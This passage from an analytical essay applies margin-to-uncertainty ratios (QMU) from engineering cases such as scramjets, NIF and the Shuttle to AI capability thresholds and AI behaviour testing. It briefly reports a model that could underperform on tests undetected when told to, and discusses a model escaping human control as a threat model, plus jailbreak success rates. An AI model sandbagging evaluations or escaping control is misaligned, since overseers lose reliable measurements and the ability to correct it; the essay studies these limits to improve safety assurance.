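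Scramjets, jet engines that burn fuel in supersonic airflow, suit QMU because their thrust peaks close to the conditions in which they fail. *A QMU approach for characterizing the operability limits of air-breathing hypersonic vehicles* (2011) used it to find the safe range of fuel flow in a simplified engine. West and Bynum's *HIFiRE Flight 2 Unstart Reliability Analysis* applied it to an experimental vehicle that had flown from Hawaii in May 2012.

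Burning fuel raises the pressure in the engine, which pushes a shock wave forward through an 8-inch duct called the isolator. If the shock gets past the front of the duct, the engine "unstarts", meaning the air entering it slows below the speed of sound. The metric is the position of the shock, and the threshold is the furthest forward position where it can remain. West and Bynum calculated both from 70 runs of a flow simulation, varying eight inputs such as the vehicle's speed, the fuel mixture and the turbulence.

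They then compared the simulation with about 150 measurements from a ground test of the engine. The shock was sometimes further forward than the simulation predicted, and they estimated the model error at 1.84 inches. Including it changed the result considerably:

| Uncertainty included | Margin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and numerical errors | 3.68 inches | 0.91 |
| The same, plus model error | 1.84 inches | 0.31 |

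West and Bynum measure the margin between the unfavorable ends of the two 95 percent ranges, so they have already subtracted the uncertainty once. The model error therefore counts twice, halving the margin and raising the uncertainty from about 4.0 to 5.9 inches. Any positive ratio means the ranges don't overlap, so 0.31 passes narrowly under this definition, although it would clearly fail at Livermore.

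An ordinary reliability calculation put the engine's chance of avoiding unstart at well over 99 percent. West and Bynum consider this figure misleading because it leaves out any effect that nobody modeled. They had omitted the vehicle's tilt relative to the airflow to save computing time, after a separate check suggested that the tilt could move the shock by up to 0.22 inches. Eight effects of that size in the same direction would use up nearly all the margin.

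The flight succeeded, but one success is consistent with either figure. The analysis also came too late to affect the launch. Engineers had used a simpler rule that half the duct must stay free. The analysis is more useful for choosing the next test. Tuning the combustion model to the ground data wouldn't help, because a narrower range of predictions would miss the measurements by more. The ground rig also lacked the vehicle's air inlet, so West and Bynum recommend a more representative test.

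Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed a similar method, independently of QMU, for the InSight lander, which reached Mars in November 2018. Like the weapons laboratories, they could not run a full test, because nobody can rehearse a complete Mars landing on Earth. *A Methodology for Determination of Entry, Descent, and Landing Design Performance Margins* (Grover, 2021) describes how they chose a few critical quantities, including peak deceleration, heating and the force on the parachute as it opens. For each one they set a limit and a "target margin" that the design should leave unused. They simulated the landing 8,001 times with random inputs and checked whether 99 percent of the results left at least that margin.

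Grover, who had helped write this policy, later developed a more systematic way to set the target margin. Analysts find the inputs that most affect each quantity and rate their confidence in how the simulation represents each input. They set a larger margin when their confidence is lower. For InSight, the method gave target margins of almost 0.5 g for deceleration (g is the acceleration of gravity on Earth) and roughly 1,600 to 1,800 pounds for the parachute force.

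Grover also estimated how much of each margin better knowledge could remove. For example, measuring the spacecraft's mass properties before launch reduced the uncertainty in its center of gravity from 0.34 to 0.13 millimeters. Grover counted the 62 percent that disappeared as epistemic and the rest as aleatory. About an eighth of the deceleration margin covered uncertainty that would shrink before landing, but none of the parachute margin did. If the parachute had had too little margin, the engineers would have had to change the design instead of waiting for better data.

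Grover reports that InSight landed with "healthy margin". This is encouraging, but one landing can't show whether the margins were about right or larger than necessary. The confidence ratings are judgments too, but they require the engineers to state how much room they are leaving for flaws in the simulation, which its 8,001 runs couldn't reveal.

### The ignition campaign that relied on its codes

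At the National Ignition Facility, the expected margin did not exist. In 1999, Livermore's designers expected the laser to exceed the ignition threshold by a factor of two. When the experiments began, outside reviewers pressed them to examine that confidence. Koonin, then the Energy Department's under secretary for science, wanted the team to keep asking, "How could we be wrong?" His *Initial Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (2010) suggested a "tree" of possible failure modes with a QMU analysis for each.

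The codes were badly wrong. According to Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go*, the best experiments produced only 20 percent of the predicted energy, even after ad hoc adjustments to the simulations. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall 2012) reports that simulations had predicted ignition, or at least substantial progress toward it. The campaign's main measure of progress was supposed to reach 1.0 but was still at 0.1.

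One cause was that the computer codes misjudged the speed at which output would fall sharply. The laser drives the outer shell of a tiny capsule inward to compress the fuel, and the designers wanted the shell to reach 370 kilometers per second. Above about 300, shell material mixed into the fuel and the output dropped. The designers already knew mixing was a danger and had included it in their measure of how likely a design was to ignite. A list of failure modes would therefore probably have included mixing, but with a threshold from the same faulty codes. Varying the codes' inputs might not have exposed the mistake either.

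Experiments exposed it within about two years of Koonin's review. A later design ignited in December 2022, releasing 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.1 megajoules of laser light, according to Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition*.

Livermore also designs warheads, and its warhead simulations are probably much more accurate than its simulations of this capsule. The laboratories can check warhead simulations against a long record of successful nuclear tests, whereas nobody had ever ignited a capsule like this with a laser. But the test record becomes a weaker check as refurbishment takes warheads further from the tested designs.

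### The Space Shuttle and 1 in 100,000

NASA once put the risk of a fatal Shuttle accident at 1 in 100,000 per flight. At that rate, it could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose one. It lost two in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a rate of about 1.5 in 100.

Flight experience could not have supported the official figure. The Shuttle had flown successfully 24 times before the Challenger accident, but even a vehicle with a 12 percent failure rate would have about a 5 percent chance of 24 straight successes (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.047).

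A margin analysis might well have exposed the danger to the space shuttle Challenger. The accident happened because hot gas escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. On earlier flights, gas had eroded such rings by as much as a third of their radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only after losing a full radius, so NASA officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all and that nobody understood why the damage varied.

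NASA had a margin of two-thirds of the O-ring's radius, but no credible estimate of the uncertainty in it. Cold stiffens rubber, and the coldest previous launch, at about 53°F, had shown some of the worst leakage. Challenger launched at about 36°F. An analyst asked for the uncertainty at that temperature would have had almost no relevant data and should have concluded that the uncertainty could exceed the margin.

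Engineers at the company that built the boosters had essentially reached this conclusion and advised against the launch the night before. Their managers overruled them, partly because the engineers couldn't prove that the cold was dangerous. A rule that the margin must exceed the uncertainty would have put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to launch. That might have prevented the launch, but managers determined to launch can also demand a smaller estimate of the uncertainty.

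It is less clear that a margin analysis would have saved Columbia. A piece of insulating foam struck its wing during launch, and engineers estimated the damage with a model based on debris hundreds of times smaller. The model predicted serious damage to the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because the model usually overestimated damage. Pessimistic values can do harm in this way, because people learn to ignore them. A best estimate with a realistic uncertainty would at least have shown how little anyone knew about the damage such a large piece of foam could do.

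But even a good analysis of the seals and the foam would not have given NASA the total risk. To estimate that, NASA needed something like the reactor studies, which add up the chances of many different accidents.

### What a system needs before the ratio means much

Analysts need a measurable quantity that is closely tied to the harm. Cladding temperature works well because overheating directly damages the fuel's container. A good ratio can be irrelevant if the quantity is only loosely tied to the harm. By mid-2012, the ignition team had reached 85 percent of the fuel density that Crandall says ignition requires. Anyone who tracked only density would have thought the team was close, although the broader measure was still at 10 percent.

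The method also requires knowing where the threshold is. *Quantifying "Cliffs" in Design Space* (2014) notes that the founding papers on QMU set up a framework without quantifying a cliff in any specific problem. It quantifies cliffs in two deliberately simple problems, a spark that ignites gas and a material that stretches until it fails. For a real system, engineers usually have to push something past its limit to find its threshold. A regulator can instead choose a limit, such as 2,200°F for cladding, which makes the threshold exact but leaves the distance to actual failure uncertain. If the threshold comes from the same model as the performance estimate, one error can make both wrong, as in the ignition campaign.

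The system must change slowly, or at least predictably, because an analysis takes time. Suppose a margin is 50 and the uncertainty is 15, but the margin shrinks by 5 a month and the analysis takes six months. By the time the analysts report a ratio of 3.3, the margin has fallen to 20 and the true ratio is 1.3. Warheads and landers change slowly enough that this is manageable. If the change depends on what people will decide, as with drilling near the repository, analysts may have to assume what those decisions will be.

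The ignition campaign and the scramjet both show why analysts need relevant tests or a model checked against them. Without the ground test, West and Bynum would have reported a ratio of 0.91 instead of 0.31, and they could not have detected the problem from their calculation. Running many simulations does not replace relevant tests, and relevance can be hard to judge. The Shuttle engineers had plenty of data, but it was on small debris.

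Finally, someone has to be able to list the ways the system can fail. This is easier for a reactor or an engine, where engineers can follow the fuel, heat and air through known parts. They can't calculate a ratio of margin to uncertainty for any failure they miss. The list is hardest to complete when an intelligent opponent is looking for gaps because, unlike corrosion, an opponent can respond to a defense by attacking somewhere else.

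## Applying the method to dangerous capabilities in AI models

AI developers need to know whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. They can't let someone try, so they test the model on safer tasks and judge how close it is to being dangerous. The weapons laboratories have a similar problem, but AI developers want performance to stay below the threshold rather than above it, so the margin is the threshold minus the model's performance.

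Nobody seems to have published a proposal to apply QMU by name to AI models, or an argument against doing so. Anyone judging the idea has to assemble the arguments from work on AI thresholds and risk.

Two papers come close. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes that developers demonstrate a "margin of safety" between their current model and a plausible version with dangerous capabilities. Developers would track the margin with proxy tasks of varying difficulty, and inspect more often if a large margin is impractical. This resembles an engineer's safety factor and has the same shortcoming, since developers would not compare the margin with an uncertainty. *Safe AI* (2022) mentions, only as a related idea, engineering methods for certifying that a system's response will very probably stay below a safety threshold. That description fits the guaranteed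 bounds of Lucas and colleagues.

### Thresholds, tests and buffers

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has committed to adding stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Seven policies also had commitments on elicitation, the effort during testing to bring out a model's full capabilities.

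OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each type of danger. The company must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before releasing a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has separate thresholds for helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons and for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones. It also has thresholds for automating research and for AI systems in positions where they could carry out sabotage.

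Developers test how close a model is to a threshold with automated benchmarks, attempts by experts to get dangerous work out of the model, and uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, also had a numerical buffer. The company wanted its tests to give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in the efficiency of the algorithms. If the company tested again each time effective compute had grown fourfold, a model that had just passed could use up a factor of four before its next test, leaving a factor of only 6/4, or 1.5, to cover every other error.

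Anthropic dropped this buffer in October 2024. It admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, because it couldn't make confident predictions with its techniques. According to the policy's changelog, the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. The 2025 version let Anthropic release a model that was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but didn't specify a distance in numbers. The current version recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained.

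Anthropic was right to drop a factor of six that it couldn't justify, but without a number, outsiders have less to check. In QMU terms, the company had a required margin but no estimate of the uncertainty the margin was supposed to cover. It could have tried to estimate that uncertainty instead of dropping the number, although the estimate would have been rough.

### The EU's safety margin

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to QMU. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code covers the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

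For the main risks, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, companies must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. They then decide whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must be appropriate for the risk and "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas:

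- **Sources of risk.** The Code's example is "capability improvements after the time of assessment".
- **Assessments.** The examples are "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments".
- **Safeguards.** Someone may circumvent, deactivate or subvert them.

This is essentially a list of what belongs in U. The Code appears to require a company to leave enough distance below the next tier to cover all these uncertainties, which means a ratio above 1. But it doesn't explain how to measure or combine them, so two companies could follow the Code and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

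"Historical accuracy" is a particularly good item. An AI developer could count how often its models turned out to be more capable than its pre-release tests had suggested, much as Eardley and colleagues counted surprising nuclear tests.

Companies must give details of their safety margins in a report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own acceptable level of risk but must do so in advance, so they can't easily relax it when they want to release a model. They can still revise their frameworks, but they have to record what changed and why.

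The requirement hasn't yet made quantitative thresholds standard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked such thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

### Acting before a threshold is confirmed

Developers have sometimes strengthened their safeguards because they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons such as biological ones. This follows the logic of QMU, because the company treated a margin it couldn't demonstrate as if it didn't exist.

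The same model had a large margin against a harder threshold. According to the news station WDBO, Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that Claude Opus 4 had been "well below" the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, so the company had aimed its safeguards mostly at novices. Anthropic wrote that the evidence for its current models is "no longer certain". A single statement about how close Claude Opus 4 was to being dangerous would have been misleading in 2025, because a model needs a separate margin for each threshold, just as a weapon needs a separate ratio for each gate.

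A more recent example is Astra, an OpenAI model that could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

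OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and a significant number of tasks were still on hold on August 18. It also monitored all of Astra's tool use. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra had crossed the threshold. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 percent on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. In expert-led trials, it also found and exploited new flaws in a hardened browser and operating system.

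OpenAI therefore had stronger safeguards in place more than three weeks before it was sure they were necessary. Waiting for proof would have been a mistake, since a false alarm would have wasted only some time and computing power. But the company published no margin or uncertainty, so we can't tell how much closer Astra had been to the threshold than earlier models, or whether another developer would have acted on the same evidence.

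### A worked ratio

Here is how a QMU analysis of such a model might look, with invented numbers. Developers have a set of test tasks, and experts judge that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60 percent of them. The new model completes 35 percent, so the margin is 25 points. There are three sources of uncertainty:

- Sampling: 6 points, because another set of similar tasks could have given a different score.
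- Elicitation: 12 points, because the testers may not have found the best prompts and tools.
- Threshold: 10 points, because the experts are unsure that danger begins at exactly 60 percent.

Adding the uncertainties gives

U = 6 + 12 + 10 = 28 points, so M/U = 25/28 ≈ 0.9

Taking the square root of the sum of the squares gives

U = √(6² + 12² + 10²) ≈ 16.7 points, so M/U = 25/16.7 ≈ 1.5

If the pass mark is 1, two developers with the same evidence but different rules would reach different verdicts. One would add safeguards, and the other would release the model without them.

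If the three figures are hard limits, the model's real score could be as high as 53 percent and the threshold as low as 50 percent, so the developers can't rule out that the model is already dangerous. If the figures are standard deviations of independent normal errors, a ratio of 1.5 means about a 7 percent chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If nobody knows the shape of the distributions, the chance could be as high as 31 percent, by Cantelli's inequality.

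Even 7 percent seems far too high for a capability that could contribute to a catastrophe. A developer who prefers the square-root rule should therefore require a ratio of at least 3, which corresponds to about 0.1 percent under the same assumptions. Which rule developers use would matter less if they set the required ratio to suit it.

Every copy of the model has the same abilities, so the 7 percent is the chance that all the copies are dangerous, not the share of copies that are. More testing can greatly reduce this uncertainty, as in the National Academies' Scenario B.

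The ratio can also help developers decide which test to run. Suppose they can afford to halve one of the uncertainties, and that the model's score and the threshold stay the same:

| Next step | Uncertainties | Ratio by adding | Ratio by square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6, 12, 10 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Use four times as many tasks | 3, 12, 10 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Improve elicitation | 6, 6, 10 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
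| Study where danger begins | 6, 12, 5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Under either rule, better elicitation helps most and additional tasks help least, though adding tasks may be the easiest option. If the 6 points are one standard deviation, the developers started with about 63 independent tasks and would need about 250 to reduce that to 3 points.

Better elicitation may also raise the score. If the model can in fact complete 43 percent of the tasks, the margin falls to 17 points and the ratios to 0.8 and 1.3. The work would still be worthwhile, because the developers would learn that the model is closer to the threshold than they thought.

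The method could also make developers' statements comparable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable. That is difficult if one company says a model is "sufficiently far away" from a threshold and another says it "cannot rule out" having crossed one. But as Livermore and Los Alamos found, ratios are comparable only if someone sets common definitions first.

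### Tests that show only a lower bound

A score of 35 percent proves that the model can complete at least 35 percent of the tasks, but not that it can't do better. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls it "extremely likely" that current tests overlook important threats or fail to bring out a model's full abilities. The second failure can have a mundane cause. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model make several attempts and keeping the best one.

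Plus or minus 12 points therefore describes the uncertainty from elicitation poorly, because the error is mostly in one direction. Developers should include the expected shortfall in their best estimate. If they think better elicitation would add between 0 and 12 points, the best estimate is 41 percent, with an uncertainty of 6 points from elicitation. The margin is then 19 points and the ratios are about 0.9 and 1.4. These are close to the original ratios, but a manager would now see a best estimate of 41 percent instead of 35.

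It is hard to know whether the shortfall is 12 points or 40. Developers could estimate it from how much the scores of earlier models rose after release, as users found better prompts and tools. This would give the figure some basis in evidence, although a new technique could add more than any previous one did.

The best way around the problem is to give testers advantages that attackers don't have. For example, they can test a version of the model without safety training, or train the model specifically for dangerous tasks. If they get more out of the model than any attacker could, their score is effectively an upper bound on the abilities attackers can use. But *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that this argument fails if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that define the trained model), because the thief can then retrain it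 too. It also fails for any model whose weights the developer publishes.

These defenses assume that the model is trying to do well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to underperform in tests, it could do so without being detected.

### Test tasks and real harm

Even a perfect score may be weak evidence that a model could cause harm. In explaining its new policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risks. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. For instance, laboratory work takes practical skills that a written test may not measure. The company also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous.

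Suppose a model scores 80 percent on the invented tasks, 20 points above the threshold. If the experts' estimate of the threshold could be off by 40 points, they can't conclude that the model is dangerous. Engineers at Sandia had the same difficulty with components that fell short of a written requirement but might have worked well in use.

Tests also stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. A careless calculation of the uncertainty would hide this problem. The usual formula for the sampling error of a score p on n tasks is

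√(p(1 − p)/n)

At a score of 100 percent, the formula gives an uncertainty of zero, even though the test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

Developers can respond with tests that more closely resemble the harm. When experts had Astra attack a hardened browser, they learned more than they could have from a benchmark of known flaws. Cyberattacks suit this approach because testers can carry out almost the whole attack on an isolated computer. They can't do the same with a biological weapon, so the link between test scores and harm rests much more on judgment. QMU should therefore work better for cyber capabilities than for biological ones.

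The threshold can also be set in terms of risk itself. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, compares several types of threshold for biological dangers. One type, a risk threshold, specifies an unacceptable combination of likelihood and severity. It is based directly on what people care about, but the Forum considers it difficult to apply reliably because future risks are so uncertain. A threshold closer to the harm is more relevant, but it is usually harder to measure how far the model is from it.

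### Thresholds written in words

The invented threshold of 60 percent is much more precise than any in the main policies. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems. According to METR, Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while the science is at an early stage, but xAI and Magic rely more on quantitative benchmarks. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

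QMU can handle some of this, because analysts include the uncertainty in the threshold as well as in the performance. If experts place the threshold anywhere between 40 and 80 percent, the threshold's uncertainty rises from 10 points to 20. The ratios fall to about 0.7 and 1.0, which gives the developer a reason to define the threshold better.

But this works only if the experts agree on what they are estimating. If one thinks "significantly help" means doubling a novice's chance of success and another thinks it means saving a few weeks, they are estimating different thresholds. Someone has to choose between them, as nuclear regulators did when they chose 2,200°F for fuel cladding.

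Anthropic has tried to make such a choice for automated AI research. One way a model can reach the threshold is by helping to double the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. In the example in Anthropic's policy, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve by a factor of 3 in a year, which makes a combined factor of 9. At double the pace, the combined factor would be 81. If the company observed a factor of 27, progress would be 1.5 times as fast as normal, because 27 is 9^1.5, and the margin would be half the normal pace.

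This is precise enough for a QMU calculation, but the definition keeps changing. Anthropic revised it in April and July 2026 and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One question was whether the threshold is crossed if AI greatly speeds up research while something else slows it down, so that overall progress stays the same. Under the July version, it isn't. That choice is defensible, but the margin could then stay the same while AI takes over more of the research.

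METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, and concluded that the company's report didn't adequately support it. METR didn't need a ratio of margin to uncertainty to reach that conclusion. But if Anthropic had stated a threshold, an estimate and an uncertainty, readers could have seen more easily which of them METR disputed.

### Models that improve between tests

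The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from just over 10 percent in early 2024 to 50 percent. In some areas, performance was doubling every eight months. Improvement that fast can quickly eliminate a margin of 25 points.

Analysts can treat this like aging in a warhead component. Suppose the score in the invented example rises by 2 points a month. With the square-root rule, the ratio falls to 1 when the margin reaches 16.7 points:

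(25 − 16.7)/2 ≈ 4 months

After six months, the margin is 13 points and the ratio is 0.8. Miller's "alarm" therefore comes after four months instead of decades, and the developers should test again before then. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with an additional analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, so a schedule like this is feasible.

The comparison with aging is limited because a detonator deteriorates gradually, while a new model can be much better than the last one. A trend line won't show how large the next step will be. In 2024, Anthropic justified its rough predictions partly by saying that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

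Slow studies are a more serious problem. Anthropic found that by the time studies of biological risk were finished, more powerful models were available. Developers could partly solve this by using long laboratory trials to help locate the threshold at which a model becomes dangerous, and quick tests to show how close each new model is to it. The threshold probably changes more slowly than the models do, so a trial can still help locate it even if the model tested is out of date. This works only if the quick tests still distinguish one model from the next.

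### Risk assessments and safety cases

Probabilistic risk assessment, which Sandia's analysts used for reactors, is an alternative to QMU for quantifying these doubts. It would cover the whole path from a model to a catastrophe. Analysts would estimate how many people might attempt an attack, how often they would get past the safeguards, how much the model would help them and what damage they would do. The EU Code similarly requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, as well as to define capability tiers.

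A risk assessment includes the safeguards, which a capability ratio leaves out. In OpenAI's tests, for example, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

If a separate filter independently blocked 95 percent of the harmful answers that get through (an invented figure), the chance would fall to about 4 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures. In some tests for its system card, OpenAI therefore used attackers that adjusted their strategy and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt.

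The weakness of this approach is that some inputs have almost no evidence behind them. Nobody knows how many people would attempt a biological attack if a model made it easier. Analysts can also overlook a failure of the safeguards themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one such failure, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. An analyst who assumed the filters blocked 95 percent of harmful answers would have been wrong about those chats, however carefully they had measured the filters elsewhere.

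A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) applies lessons from systems such as aircraft flight controls to AI, and one of its main questions is "What is the system?" The question matters for AI because a model with filters and no internet access may be much safer than the same model without filters on a developer's own network.

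Analysts can attach a probability to each claim. If a safety case depends on three claims and the developer is 95 percent confident in each, there is at least an 85 percent chance that all three are true. Analysts can also include the possibility that the whole argument is wrong. Suppose a developer is 95 percent confident in an argument that the chance of a catastrophe is at most 1 in 10,000. If the argument is wrong, the chance could be anything up to 1, so the overall bound is

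0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05

The bound is about 5 percent, and almost all of it comes from doubt about the argument. If the argument put the risk at 1 in a million instead, the bound would hardly change. QMU analysts could make a similar mistake by refining a ratio while ignoring the chance that they had tested the wrong thing. The 95 percent confidence in the argument is itself a judgment, and people who write safety cases about their own products have reasons to set it high.

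Safety cases can also leave out the uncertainty that QMU is meant to capture. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an organization accepts an AI system because its estimated risk score is 0.18 and the threshold is 0.25. The margin is 0.07. If the uncertainty is 0.05, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 1.4, but if it is 0.10, the ratio is 0.7 and the organization shouldn't be confident that the system meets its standard. It is easy to compare two estimates as if they were exact, as this example does, even though the paper recommends confidence bounds for measured rates of harm.

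The methods can work together. A developer could use a ratio in a safety case as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Once the ratio falls below 1, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards are good enough, as OpenAI did for Astra. A risk assessment is then much more useful than a capability ratio, because it estimates how often the safeguards would fail and what would happen if they did.

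## Applying the method to how an AI system behaves

A model that could attack a power grid does no harm until it attacks one or helps someone else do so. Capability tests don't measure the model's conduct, meaning what it does when it has a harmful option. Developers depend on good conduct as soon as they give a capable model access to anything important.

The margin for an AI system's behavior can be defined as T − p, where p is the chance that the model acts harmfully in a single use and T is the highest chance the developer will accept. The uncertainty is mostly about p, because the developer chooses T.

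Estimating p is much harder, partly because it depends on what people ask the model to do. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, stress that such a probability holds only for a particular mix of prompts. They offer their figures for comparing models, not as the rates users would experience. A developer who states a margin for a model's behavior therefore has to say which uses it covers, just as Livermore's analysts specify an "old and cold" weapon.

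### The case nobody can test safely

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Suppose a company gives a model enough access that it could escape human control if it tried. To test directly whether it would try, the company would have to give it a real chance to escape. If the model took that chance, the company might not get another try. The company therefore has to test the model on safe inputs, where it cannot escape, and infer what it would do on dangerous ones.

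The weapons laboratories also have to judge a case they don't test, but for a different reason. The United States stopped nuclear testing by choice and could resume it. When a device fizzled in a test, its designers could learn from the failure and try again. If an AI model failed the decisive test of its conduct, the result could be the catastrophe the test was meant to rule out.

The laboratories can also extrapolate from records of more than 1,000 nuclear explosions, including some that surprised their designers. AI developers have no comparable archive of models that had a real chance to cause a catastrophe. The weapon codes had gaps and adjustable parameters, but the basic laws of physics are the same for every warhead. No theory of similar quality predicts how a trained network will respond to a new kind of input.

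AI developers have one large advantage in that safe tests are cheap. The United States never fired a series of identical nuclear devices, but a developer can give a model the same prompt 10,000 times, then change one word and repeat the experiment. Carlsmith thinks this could support a rigorous science of AI behavior, perhaps eventually better than our understanding of human behavior. But all these tests are on the safe side of the gap, like the 50 summer runs of the petrol engine, which gave little evidence about whether it would start in January.

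Carlsmith doesn't think the problem is hopeless. People can be confident that a good friend wouldn't kill them given the chance, even if the friend has never had the chance. Engineers also landed astronauts on the moon on the first attempt. But both examples depend on knowledge that AI developers mostly lack. We know how people usually treat their friends, and the engineers had settled physics and could rehearse many parts of the mission.

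A model also needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, not on every imaginable one. Doing so even once is meaningful evidence for the approach that produced the model. But a more capable model will have new dangerous options, so developers will again have to rely on an approach they haven't tried under those conditions. They may also have fewer safe tests to rely on, because a model that is good at hacking is dangerous to run on an ordinary network.

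### What a run of clean tests proves

Most harmful acts are far less serious than an escape, and developers can count them. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent trials and sees no harmful act. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^10,000

This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 in 10,000, so the developer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher. For n trials without a failure, the upper bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to the sizes of existing safety tests, including the 520 and 2,100 prompts in this table:

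| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the rate | Harmful acts it allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | about 5,700 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | about 1,400 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | about 1 |

This gives a simple confidence ratio. The best estimate of the rate is zero, so the margin is T and the uncertainty is 3/n:

M/U = T/(3/n) = nT/3

With 10,000 trials without a harmful act, the ratio is 3.3 if the developer will accept one harmful act in 1,000 uses, but 0.003 if the limit is one in a million. As with Sandia's tolerance ratio, more testing raises the ratio even if the model stays the same.

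A model with an unacceptable failure rate will often pass a small test. If a model acts harmfully once in 1,000 uses, it has a 73 percent chance of completing a 313-prompt test without a failure. To reduce that chance below 5 percent, testers need about 3,000 prompts. Engineers require some critical systems to have failure rates too low to verify by counting failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that testers would need about 3 billion runs without a failure to show a failure rate of at most one in a billion.

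Developers don't always publish enough to calculate even these bounds. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported result of 0 percent, without the number of trials or a rounding rule, doesn't show that there were no failures. If a company rounds to one decimal place, 0.0 percent could mean nearly 500 failures in a million trials. Publishing the number of trials and the upper bound would take almost no extra work.

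*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical guarantees for AI agents hold only under assumptions that audits don't test. The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If 10,000 trials are minor variations on 50 situations, they may contain little more information than 50 trials.

### Copies that fail together

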